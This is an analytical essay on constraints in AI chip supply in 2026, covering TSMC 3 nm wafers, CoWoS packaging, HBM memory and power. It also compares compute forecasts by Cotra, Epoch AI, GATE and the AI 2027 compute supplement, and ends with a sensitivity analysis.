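Logic became a serious constraint in 2026, when NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD moved their main AI chips to TSMC's 3 nm process at about the same time. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis' estimate that AI takes just under 60 percent of 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027. SemiAnalysis also expected the 3 nm lines to run above 100 percent of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, which is possible because TSMC moves some manufacturing steps to other factories.

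The rise from about 11 percent to 60 percent is smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI's 11 percent is a share of all wafers from 3 to 5 nm and the 60 percent is a share of 3 nm wafers only. In late 2025, 3 nm wafers were about two fifths of the 3 to 5 nm total, so 60 percent of them is about a quarter of that total, before counting any AI chips still made at 5 nm.

Packaging capacity also tightened. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said it was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". By September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift* that 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply. New bottlenecks have therefore appeared faster than the industry has removed old ones.

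### Why a small share of logic was a softer limit

When a factory's output is fixed, a group of buyers can still get more of it by taking some from other buyers. A group with share s can multiply its supply by at most 1/s. The four designers had 97 percent of HBM, so they could gain only 3 percent more. They could gain 19 percent more packaging, since they had 84 percent of it, and could in principle get nine times as much leading-edge logic, since they had only 11 percent. Doubling the designers' logic supply would have required the other buyers, mostly makers of phones, computers and networking equipment, to give up about an eighth of their wafers.

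AI chip designers could also afford to outbid them. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $52.1 billion on components in 2025, including $31.5 billion on HBM and only $7.0 billion on logic wafers. If wafers had cost 50 percent more, the designers' component bill would have risen by less than 7 percent. Few phone makers get as much value from a wafer as NVIDIA does. AI chips accounted for less than 0.2 percent of wafers started in 2024 but about 20 percent of the industry's revenue, according to analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*.

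TSMC doesn't auction its wafers. On its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company described its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic", and its CEO, C.C. Wei, has said that he doesn't want to squeeze customers out of the market with sudden price rises. Wafers have moved to AI partly because expensive memory has raised phone prices and weakened phone sales, leaving TSMC with more 3 nm capacity for AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers used for phones would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs.

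AI chipmakers are running out of capacity to take over from other buyers. If AI chips use 86 percent of 3 nm wafers in 2027, taking all the rest would increase their wafer supply by only 16 percent, about the same increase that was possible in packaging at the end of 2025.

HBM would also look less like a hard limit if it were counted as part of the wider DRAM market. Almost nobody except AI chip designers buys HBM, but it is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and manufacturers can switch wafers from one to the other. AI companies have in effect been outbidding phone and computer makers for memory as well. But a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and the switch requires equipment for stacking the dies. That makes HBM harder to expand than logic was in 2025, but not as hard as AI's 97 percent share suggests.

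### The decisions behind the shortages

TSMC was slow to raise its investment after the AI boom began in late 2022. SemiAnalysis points out that the company's capital spending didn't exceed its previous peak until 2025. TSMC spent about $30 billion in 2023, judging by its three-year total of $101 billion, then $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026, it planned to spend $52 to $56 billion that year, and in July it raised the plan to $60 to $64 billion.

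With hindsight, TSMC built too little in 2023 and 2024. It was cautious because factories last much longer than orders do, and customers' forecasts tend to be too high. Wei said in July that he believes each customer tries to tell him the truth about its demand, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth", because chief executives have to be aggressive. Asked in January whether AI demand was real, he said he was "also very nervous about it", because a large mistake would be a disaster for TSMC.

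Memory makers have been at least as cautious, having lived through several cycles of shortage and glut. Bajarin says that chip companies fear being stuck in seven or eight years with capacity they can't use. Micron has said it can supply only about half to two thirds of the demand it expects from key customers. Its customers' orders are an unreliable guide to demand, because buyers who fear a shortage order the same parts from several suppliers and later cancel some of the orders.

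Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, and even for the lithography machines for them. A customer who pays for a plant takes on much of the risk that nobody will need it. Such offers make sense only if the customers believe that SK Hynix could make more memory and that money or risk is holding it back.

Export controls left more HBM for American designers by removing Chinese competitors from the market, though they did not increase the world's output. They also tied up some of that HBM in unsold chips. NVIDIA had 700,000 H200s in storage and reportedly meant to sell most of them in China once the government allowed it. Those 700,000 chips contained enough gigabytes of memory for about 340,000 B300s. NVIDIA also had to write off H20s, which shows that a change in the rules can waste supply as well as redirect it.

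### What manufacturers plan to build

In May 2026, the market research firm TrendForce reported that TSMC expected capacity for 2 nm and A16, the next process in the same family, to grow by 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028. TSMC also expected CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027.

Both rates are averages over several years, so growth in any single year can differ considerably. Growth of 70 percent a year for two years would multiply 2 nm capacity by 2.9. In October, TSMC said that its 2 nm capacity would more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). If the earlier two-year total still holds, that leaves growth of less than 45 percent for 2028. The CoWoS figure also includes several years that have already passed. The midpoints of Epoch AI's CoWoS capacity estimates rise by 87 percent over 2025 but only 43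 percent over 2026. TrendForce's higher estimates, which Tom's Hardware cites, imply growth of about 67 percent for 2026.

New capacity doesn't immediately produce more chips, either. TSMC vice president B.Z. Tien said A16 was on track for production in the second half of 2026, Focus Taiwan reported, but Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026) found it listed under 2027 on the company's own chart. The two dates may be compatible. 周 (2026) explains in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* that the process is due to be ready in late 2026, but that the volume depends on when customers launch products that use it.

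*台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, including a second Arizona factory that should start production in the third quarter of 2027 and an additional 3 nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan, due in the first half of 2028. In July, TSMC also announced a further $100 billion of investment in Arizona. It gave no dates and said the schedule would depend on the market, so this investment is better treated as an option to build than as a forecast of output.

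TSMC's spending plan is also demanding. The company spent $40.64 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach even the bottom of its range, it has to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40 percent more than in the third. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company kept the range in October and expects spending to keep rising with demand through 2028.

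All of these factories need EUV lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. On TSMC's July call, a Morgan Stanley analyst said ASML had announced the day before that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028. He didn't say how many machines this would add, and his main worry was that TSMC's competitors would buy them first. TSMC said it plans well ahead with its equipment suppliers and foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion. It doesn't intend to use ASML's newest machines, called High-NA EUV, which print finer lines, until 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

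### Silicon or electricity

People in the industry disagree about whether chips or electricity is scarcer. TSMC's Wei says he asked cloud companies, which told him that they had started arranging power five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". He added that TSMC had looked into the supply of turbines, cooling systems and server racks and found no problem so far. In July he said that the company also checks the progress of its customers' data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage.

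Bajarin disagrees. "Even if we make all these GPUs, we can't really house them," he told Tom's Hardware, because there isn't enough power.

Neither statement is strong evidence. Wei was passing on what cloud companies told him, and they have a reason to play down their problems with power because they want TSMC to build more factories. Bajarin gave no figures for the shortfall. He also describes chip supply as tight, and his remark is about what would happen if chips became plentiful, so it could be true even if power is not the tighter limit today.

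Prices suggest that chip supply, rather than electricity, is the main bottleneck in 2026. Wei mentioned a memory maker with a gross margin of 86 percent, compared with TSMC's 68 percent. If electricity were the main limit, buyers would have little reason to pay so much for components of chips they couldn't power. Some buyers may be stockpiling, which would weaken this argument, and the main bottleneck can differ between regions and companies.

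More silicon would quickly make power a bigger problem. The 700,000 extra Rubin GPUs that could be made from phone wafers would draw 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts each, or 1.3 to 1.6 gigawatts together, not counting the rest of the data centre. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025.

### Does output respond to investment?

A capacity limit and a physical ceiling can look alike for a year or two because output levels off in both cases. They differ in how output responds to higher prices and investment. If output rises after roughly the time it takes to build a plant, capacity was the limit. If it is still flat by then, the cause lies elsewhere, possibly in physics. Processor clock speeds, for example, stayed flat after the mid-2000s however much the industry spent. Forecasters have to decide in advance how long to wait for a response, or they can always claim that it is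 too early to judge.

Packaging supply has clearly responded to demand. CoWoS capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Packaging is tight again in 2026 because demand grew even faster, so a supply response doesn't mean that a shortage will end soon. Growth in wafer capacity will also overstate growth in the number of packages, because packages are getting bigger. TSMC now makes them with a base 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, and plans to reach 14 times in 2028. By area alone, a wafer has room for about 15 packages of the present size but only 5 of the larger size, although each larger package will hold more silicon and memory.

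The evidence for memory is good but less direct. HBM sales rose from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Higher prices also raise dollar sales, so this increase alone doesn't prove that output grew. But NVIDIA used twice as many packaging wafers in 2025 as in 2024, and each of its newer chips carried more memory, so manufacturers must have made much more HBM. They increased output quickly by converting capacity from ordinary memory. New plants will take longer to add output, and if HBM output stalled after they opened, the case for a capacity limit would be much weaker.

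In lithography, the number of machines and how finely they print are separate questions. ASML's announced expansion can't be tested before 2028. So far, a shortage of machines hasn't stopped TSMC from making more wafers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC's output of 3 to 5 nm wafers rose 2.3-fold between early 2024 and late 2025, though some of the increase came from using existing factories more fully.

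Extra spending does far less to advance finer printing. TSMC says that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build the factories and reach full production, and that A14 will fit only about 20 percent more transistors in a given area than 2 nm. Each unit of wafer capacity also costs substantially more at 2 nm than at 3 nm, and will cost still more at A14. The same investment therefore buys fewer wafers with each generation, so physical limits on transistors can slow capacity growth by raising costs well before they stop it.

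The supply of electric power is also slow to expand because plants, grid connections and permits take years, although no physical law prevents utilities from generating a few more gigawatts. If the delay is five or six years, investment that began with the AI boom in 2023 won't have its full effect until 2028 or 2029.

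## Forecasts that combine physical limits with investment and production

A forecast of total AI compute has to account for how good chips can get, how much buyers will spend, how quickly factories and power plants can respond to demand, and how these factors affect each other. If investors pull out, for example, chipmakers have less money for research, so chips improve more slowly. The main combined forecasts since 2020 model these dependencies very differently, and some are now old enough to compare with actual outcomes.

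### Cotra's separate curves

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated when somebody could afford to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. People call her draft report "Bio Anchors" because she based the computation such a system would need on biological quantities, such as the computing done by a human brain. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that she multiplied three factors to get the computation a developer could afford:

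effective compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in software that lets developers get the same result with less computation. Each factor follows a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off.

Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years at first and level off by 2100 after a millionfold gain. At a constant pace, that gain would take 50 years, so she allowed about three decades for the slowdown. Spending could rise to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, about twice the share the United States spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The model projects spending and hardware separately, so it leaves out any effect of a spending boom on chip research or of a hardware stall on investment.

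The millionfold gain is not a physical limit. Cotra itemized only the first 144-fold, which she thought possible in about 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Slower progress would contribute three factors of 2, because chipmakers could spread research costs over more years, buyers could use each chip for longer, and production could become larger and more specialized. She did not break down the remaining factor of about 7,000. In passages quoted by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, Cotra bet that new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing, would eventually allow progress beyond the point where silicon chips plateau. She called her hardware price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of her estimates and trusted them only until about 2040.

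Ordinary CMOS chips probably couldn't deliver the whole millionfold gain. Cotra's reference chip was NVIDIA's V100, which at peak speed performs 4 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per dollar when rented at about $1 an hour. A millionfold gain would bring that to 4 × 10²³, about 40 times the 10²² operations per dollar that electricity costs alone would allow at the CMOS energy ceiling. Switching to 4-bit operations closes most of that gap.

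The hardware part of the forecast has been accurate so far. It had price-performance doubling every 2.5 years, or growing 32 percent a year, and the measured growth is about 30 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra was also close on spending. The article relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and Epoch's projections from companies' plans. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Crox puts the growth at 10.7-fold.

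On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the error came from underestimating software progress. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, while the later estimate is 200 percent. Much of the rest came from longer training runs, which both models left out. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2043.

### Epoch AI's four bounds

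Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) asks whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It has no spending curve. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each input would allow, and the lowest of these bounds limits the whole:

largest run = min(power, chips, data, latency)

| Input | Supply in 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
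| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | delays in current GPU systems | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint. Latency depends more directly on physics than the other constraints it examined, which are limits on capacity or on how much text and video people have produced. Each update to a model during training has to finish before the next begins. For data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, where signals travel at two thirds of the speed of light, one update needs at least 110 milliseconds for communication. A 300-day run therefore has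 time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per update, this allows a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so distance alone wouldn't limit training runs this decade.

Taking the lowest central estimate among several uncertain limits can overstate how large a training run is likely to be feasible. If power and chips each have an independent 50% chance of allowing a run of a given size, the chance that both allow it is only 25%. Epoch AI's central figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is the geometric midpoint of the power range for training across many sites. It should be somewhat lower if there is a real chance that chips or data will run out first.

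The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts of installed power. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected hardware to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power required by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. On the supply side, American data centres would have 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030. One company might hold a third of this and use 80 percent of its share for one run, or 8 gigawatts.

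Since then the assumption about run length has looked too optimistic, because the largest runs with known durations have stayed at about three months. Without the factor of three from longer runs, the same run needs 17 gigawatts, twice what Epoch AI expected one company to have. But the supply estimate now looks too low. Epoch AI had deliberately assumed that power would grow no faster than utilities and analysts predicted. In a later article, it reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, as much as the 2024 analysis projected for the leading company in 2030. This is a company's forecast of its own growth, so it may slip, but if it holds, the errors in run length and power supply largely cancel.

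In its chip estimate, Epoch AI correctly predicted that packaging and memory would run short first. But it assumed that data-centre GPUs would use about 20 percent of leading-edge wafers and that wafers were unlikely to be the main limit. By 2026, AI accounted for more than half of TSMC's 3 nm output, and those wafers were scarce. Epoch AI had considered such a large share plausible but left it out of its main estimate.

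Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment and energy can continue until 2030. It lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons why this growth might not continue. A calculation of technical feasibility would not include either factor.

### GATE

*GATE* includes investment in its model. Each year, a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker acting for the whole economy, divides output between consumption and investment to maximize the discounted value of consumption. The planner can invest in AI hardware, chip research, software research or ordinary capital. AI then automates tasks and raises output, which funds more investment.

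Hardware efficiency H is the number of FLOP per year that one dollar of hardware provides. Its growth rate is

(dH/dt) / H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × (ln H_max − ln H) / (ln H_max − ln H₀)

R is spending on chip research, H₀ is the efficiency at the start, and H_max is the ceiling. θ sets how productive research is, a positive φ makes progress harder as chips improve, and λ sets how strongly extra spending speeds up progress. The last factor is 1 at the start and falls to 0 at the ceiling. When hardware has covered half the distance from H₀ to H_max on a logarithmic scale, it improves at half the rate it would without the ceiling.

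The slowing factor makes a large difference to forecast dates. If the ceiling is 200 times today's efficiency and research effort would otherwise raise efficiency by 35 percent a year, a straight extrapolation reaches the ceiling in about 18 years. With the slowing factor, hardware is only 28 times as efficient as today's by then, and it never quite reaches the ceiling.

Buying hardware quickly costs extra because supply chains can't expand at once. If Q is the existing stock of compute and I is what the new hardware would cost without bottlenecks, the planner has to pay

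total cost = Q / (χaH) × [(aIH/Q + 1)^χ − 1]

where a and χ set how steeply the cost rises. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2. With χ = 3 and a = 1, chosen here only as an example, adding 30 percent to the stock in a year costs 1.3 times the normal price. Adding 100 percent costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding 900 percent costs 37 times.

The stock also wears out and becomes obsolete, at a rate δ of about 30 percent a year:

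dQ/dt = IH − δQ

Replacements make up about a fifth of purchases if the stock of hardware grows threefold a year, but more than half if it grows only 1.3-fold. A slowdown in purchases therefore reduces growth more than proportionally.

The last equation limits the heat that computing releases into the environment:

usable compute = Q / (1 + Q/C)

Usable compute is nearly equal to Q while Q is small and can never exceed C, which *GATE* sets at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. This is the CMOS energy ceiling times 1 percent of the solar energy that Earth receives in a year. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 can perform about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, about 300 million times less than C. Even if the stock tripled every year, it would take 18 years to reach C. This comparison mixes number formats, since the CMOS ceiling is for 4-bit operations and the H100 figure is for 16-bit ones. Using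 16-bit operations for both lowers C about 16-fold but brings the date forward by only two and a half years.

With these equations, the optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, a result that Epoch AI, which built *GATE*, calls dubious. It objects that nobody knows the returns. A developer who expands a thousandfold at once and is wrong about the returns loses a thousand times as much, so real investors expand in steps and check the results each time. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

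The *GATE* paper partly addresses this objection. Its basic version gives the planner perfect foresight, but an optional module makes the planner uncertain how much compute automation requires and lets it learn from results. The paper predicts that this will make investment more moderate. A second module makes the planner undervalue research whose benefits go to others. Both modules help, but neither adds a waiting time for new capacity. In *GATE*, enough money can buy almost any rate of expansion, whereas a real factory that takes four years to build may still take three if the buyer pays ten times the price.

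### Lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI proposed an alternative that centers on waiting time. The more compute a developer wants, the longer the delay between planning a project and using it.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
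| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. However, each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times, which would delay the cluster to around 2035.

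The first date is easy to check. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, which takes 5.3 years at 2.2-fold growth, from mid-2025 to late 2030. The second is harder. A 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year per step gives 2032. Epoch AI says that the delays accumulate but gives no formula. One reading that does lead to 2035 is that investors wait for the results of each expansion before starting the next. Every 2.2-fold step then takes a year plus all the lead time added since the start, and the total delay is

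delay = L² / (2g)

Here L is the number of tenfold steps (1.82), and g is the number of steps per year under the earlier trend (0.34). The delay comes to 4.9 years.

The result depends heavily on the year added to lead times for each tenfold step. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch AI considers that lead times might grow by 4 months per step "instead of 8 months", although its main calculation uses a year. In the formula above, 8 months per step gives early 2034 and 4 months gives 2032.

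Spending in 2026 doesn't show the predicted slowdown. On this reading, OpenAI's compute should have grown about twofold in the first year, but the company planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. Some of the increase pays for higher prices, and annual spending isn't the same as the stock of compute. Developers also decided on much of the 2026 capacity in earlier years, so lead times could still slow growth later. But the assumption that investors wait for results before each step looks weak, since AI companies have signed contracts for years ahead. There is a slight hint of slowing in power capacity, which will have grown 2.5-fold a year if OpenAI has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, compared with threefold from 2023 to 2025.

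### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid AI progress, published in April 2025. Its hardware supplement, by Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, forecasts the world's stock of AI compute from the supply side:

growth in stock = growth in chip efficiency × growth in chip production = 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25 a year

Chip efficiency here means performance per unit of die area, so bigger chips count as more production. For production, Dean expected packaging and HBM capacity to double each year but subtracted about a sixth because newer chips are harder to make. Money doesn't limit growth in this part of the forecast.

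| End of year | Chips made that year, million H100-equivalents | Total stock, million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million, partly because Dean overestimated the stock at the start of the year but underestimated its growth. Epoch AI estimates that the stock grew about threefold in 2025, which implies that it started the year at around 7 million. Epoch AI puts growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. The latest yearly rate is lower, at 2.6-fold, but still slightly faster than Dean forecast. At that rate, the stock would be about 52 million at the end of 2026, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million.

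The two sources count slightly different things. Epoch AI weights chips by their peak 8-bit speed. Dean multiplies speed by the number of bits, as American export rules do, and leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of the H100's performance. Dean's figures also imply that at most 18 percent of the stock drops out in any year, and none in 2027, far less than the 30 percent depreciation in *GATE*.

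Definitions matter even more for chip efficiency, where Dean's forecast was too high or too low depending on the number format. Dean projected that Rubin would perform 6 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and be 2.5 times as efficient as the H100. Rubin reaches 4 × 10¹⁵ on about 2.1 times the die area, which makes it only 1.9 times as efficient per unit of die area. But its 8-bit speed is almost nine times the H100's, so in Dean's own unit it is about 4.2 times as efficient.

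Dean expected wafers to become a limit only after 2027, when growth in chip production would fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If efficiency keeps rising 1.35-fold a year, the stock of computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year. The shortage of 3 nm wafers arrived at least a year earlier than Dean expected.

### What slower compute growth does to capability forecasts

A slowdown in compute matters more if it also slows software progress. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, so with less compute they can run fewer experiments, or only smaller ones. Epoch AI expects this to make new algorithms harder to find.

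Crox's figures show how much depends on this link. Computation has recently grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, which together make 10.7-fold. Suppose that growth in computation halves on a logarithmic scale, to 1.9-fold:

- If algorithms keep improving at the old rate, effective compute grows 5.7-fold a year. A capability that was five years away on the old trend is now almost seven years away.
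- If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, effective compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and the same capability is ten years away.

In *GATE*, software progress depends on the money spent on software research, not on the compute available for experiments. A chip shortage that left research budgets intact would therefore have the milder effect. The effect could also come late, because developers can make up for slower growth in chip supply by using a larger share of their chips for training. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two more years. If AI systems take over much of the research, past growth rates are a poor guide to how strong the link between compute and software progress will be.

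### Sensitivity at two, five and fifteen years

A sensitivity analysis changes a model's assumptions and records how much the result changes. The table uses the simplest kind, which changes one assumption at a time, to test a model of the world's stock of AI compute. The model multiplies efficiency by production, as Dean does, and slows efficiency growth near a ceiling, as *GATE* does. Efficiency initially grows 1.35-fold a year towards a 200-fold ceiling, except where the table changes those assumptions. Each result is the high outcome divided by the low one.

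| Assumption | Low and high values | 2 years | 5 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in operation at the start | 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Initial growth in chip efficiency | 1.2 and 1.4 a year | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Growth in chip production | 1.25 and 1.65 a year | 1.7 | 4.0 | 64 |
| Ceiling on efficiency | 50-fold and 1,000-fold | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

In a two-year forecast, uncertainty about how many chips are already running matters about as much as uncertainty about how fast chips will improve. In a five-year forecast, production growth matters most. The physical ceiling hardly affects either forecast. Even after 15 years, a ceiling 20 times higher gives less than twice as much compute, because hardware is still well below either ceiling.

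The table's range for production is too wide at both two years and 15 years. Factories and packaging lines already under construction determine much of what can be produced over two years. Over 15 years, growth of 1.65-fold a year would mean about 1,800 times as many chips. If power per unit of chip area stayed the same, the 15 gigawatts that Dean gives for AI in 2025 would become 27,000 gigawatts, more than 50 times the average output of all American power plants in 2023. Power or money would run out long before then. A long-range forecast therefore needs a model of how spending and construction slow down more than it needs a better estimate of the ceiling.

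A forecaster can also replace several inputs with somebody else's. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) about hardware prices, spending and algorithms. Cotra's model, with its original inputs, gave a 46 percent chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050. Hadshar reports that the same model gave 35 percent by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs. By 2023, some of the tournament's forecasts had proved inaccurate, even though they were two years newer than Cotra's. A model can't make up for poor inputs, but replacing inputs shows how much of a disagreement they explain. A forecaster can't run this test when extrapolating total training compute directly, as Epoch AI once did instead of using Cotra's separate factors.

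Sensitivity analysis covers only the inputs that the forecaster varies. Cotra's estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, yet her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to timelines as short as the present median. This was because the model treated the growth rates of price-performance and algorithms as single numbers when they should have been distributions, a problem that Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote Epoch AI's GPU forecast, had pointed out. Those rates turned out to affect the timeline more than the compute requirement did. Gaining 12 orders of magnitude takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold, while raising the requirement tenfold adds only one or two years.

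Varying the growth rates independently would still understate the risk, because the same events move several of them. If investors lose confidence, chipmakers build fewer factories and have less money for research. In the table, the five-year ranges for efficiency and production combine to a spread of about 4.5-fold if the two are independent, and 7.3-fold if they rise and fall together.
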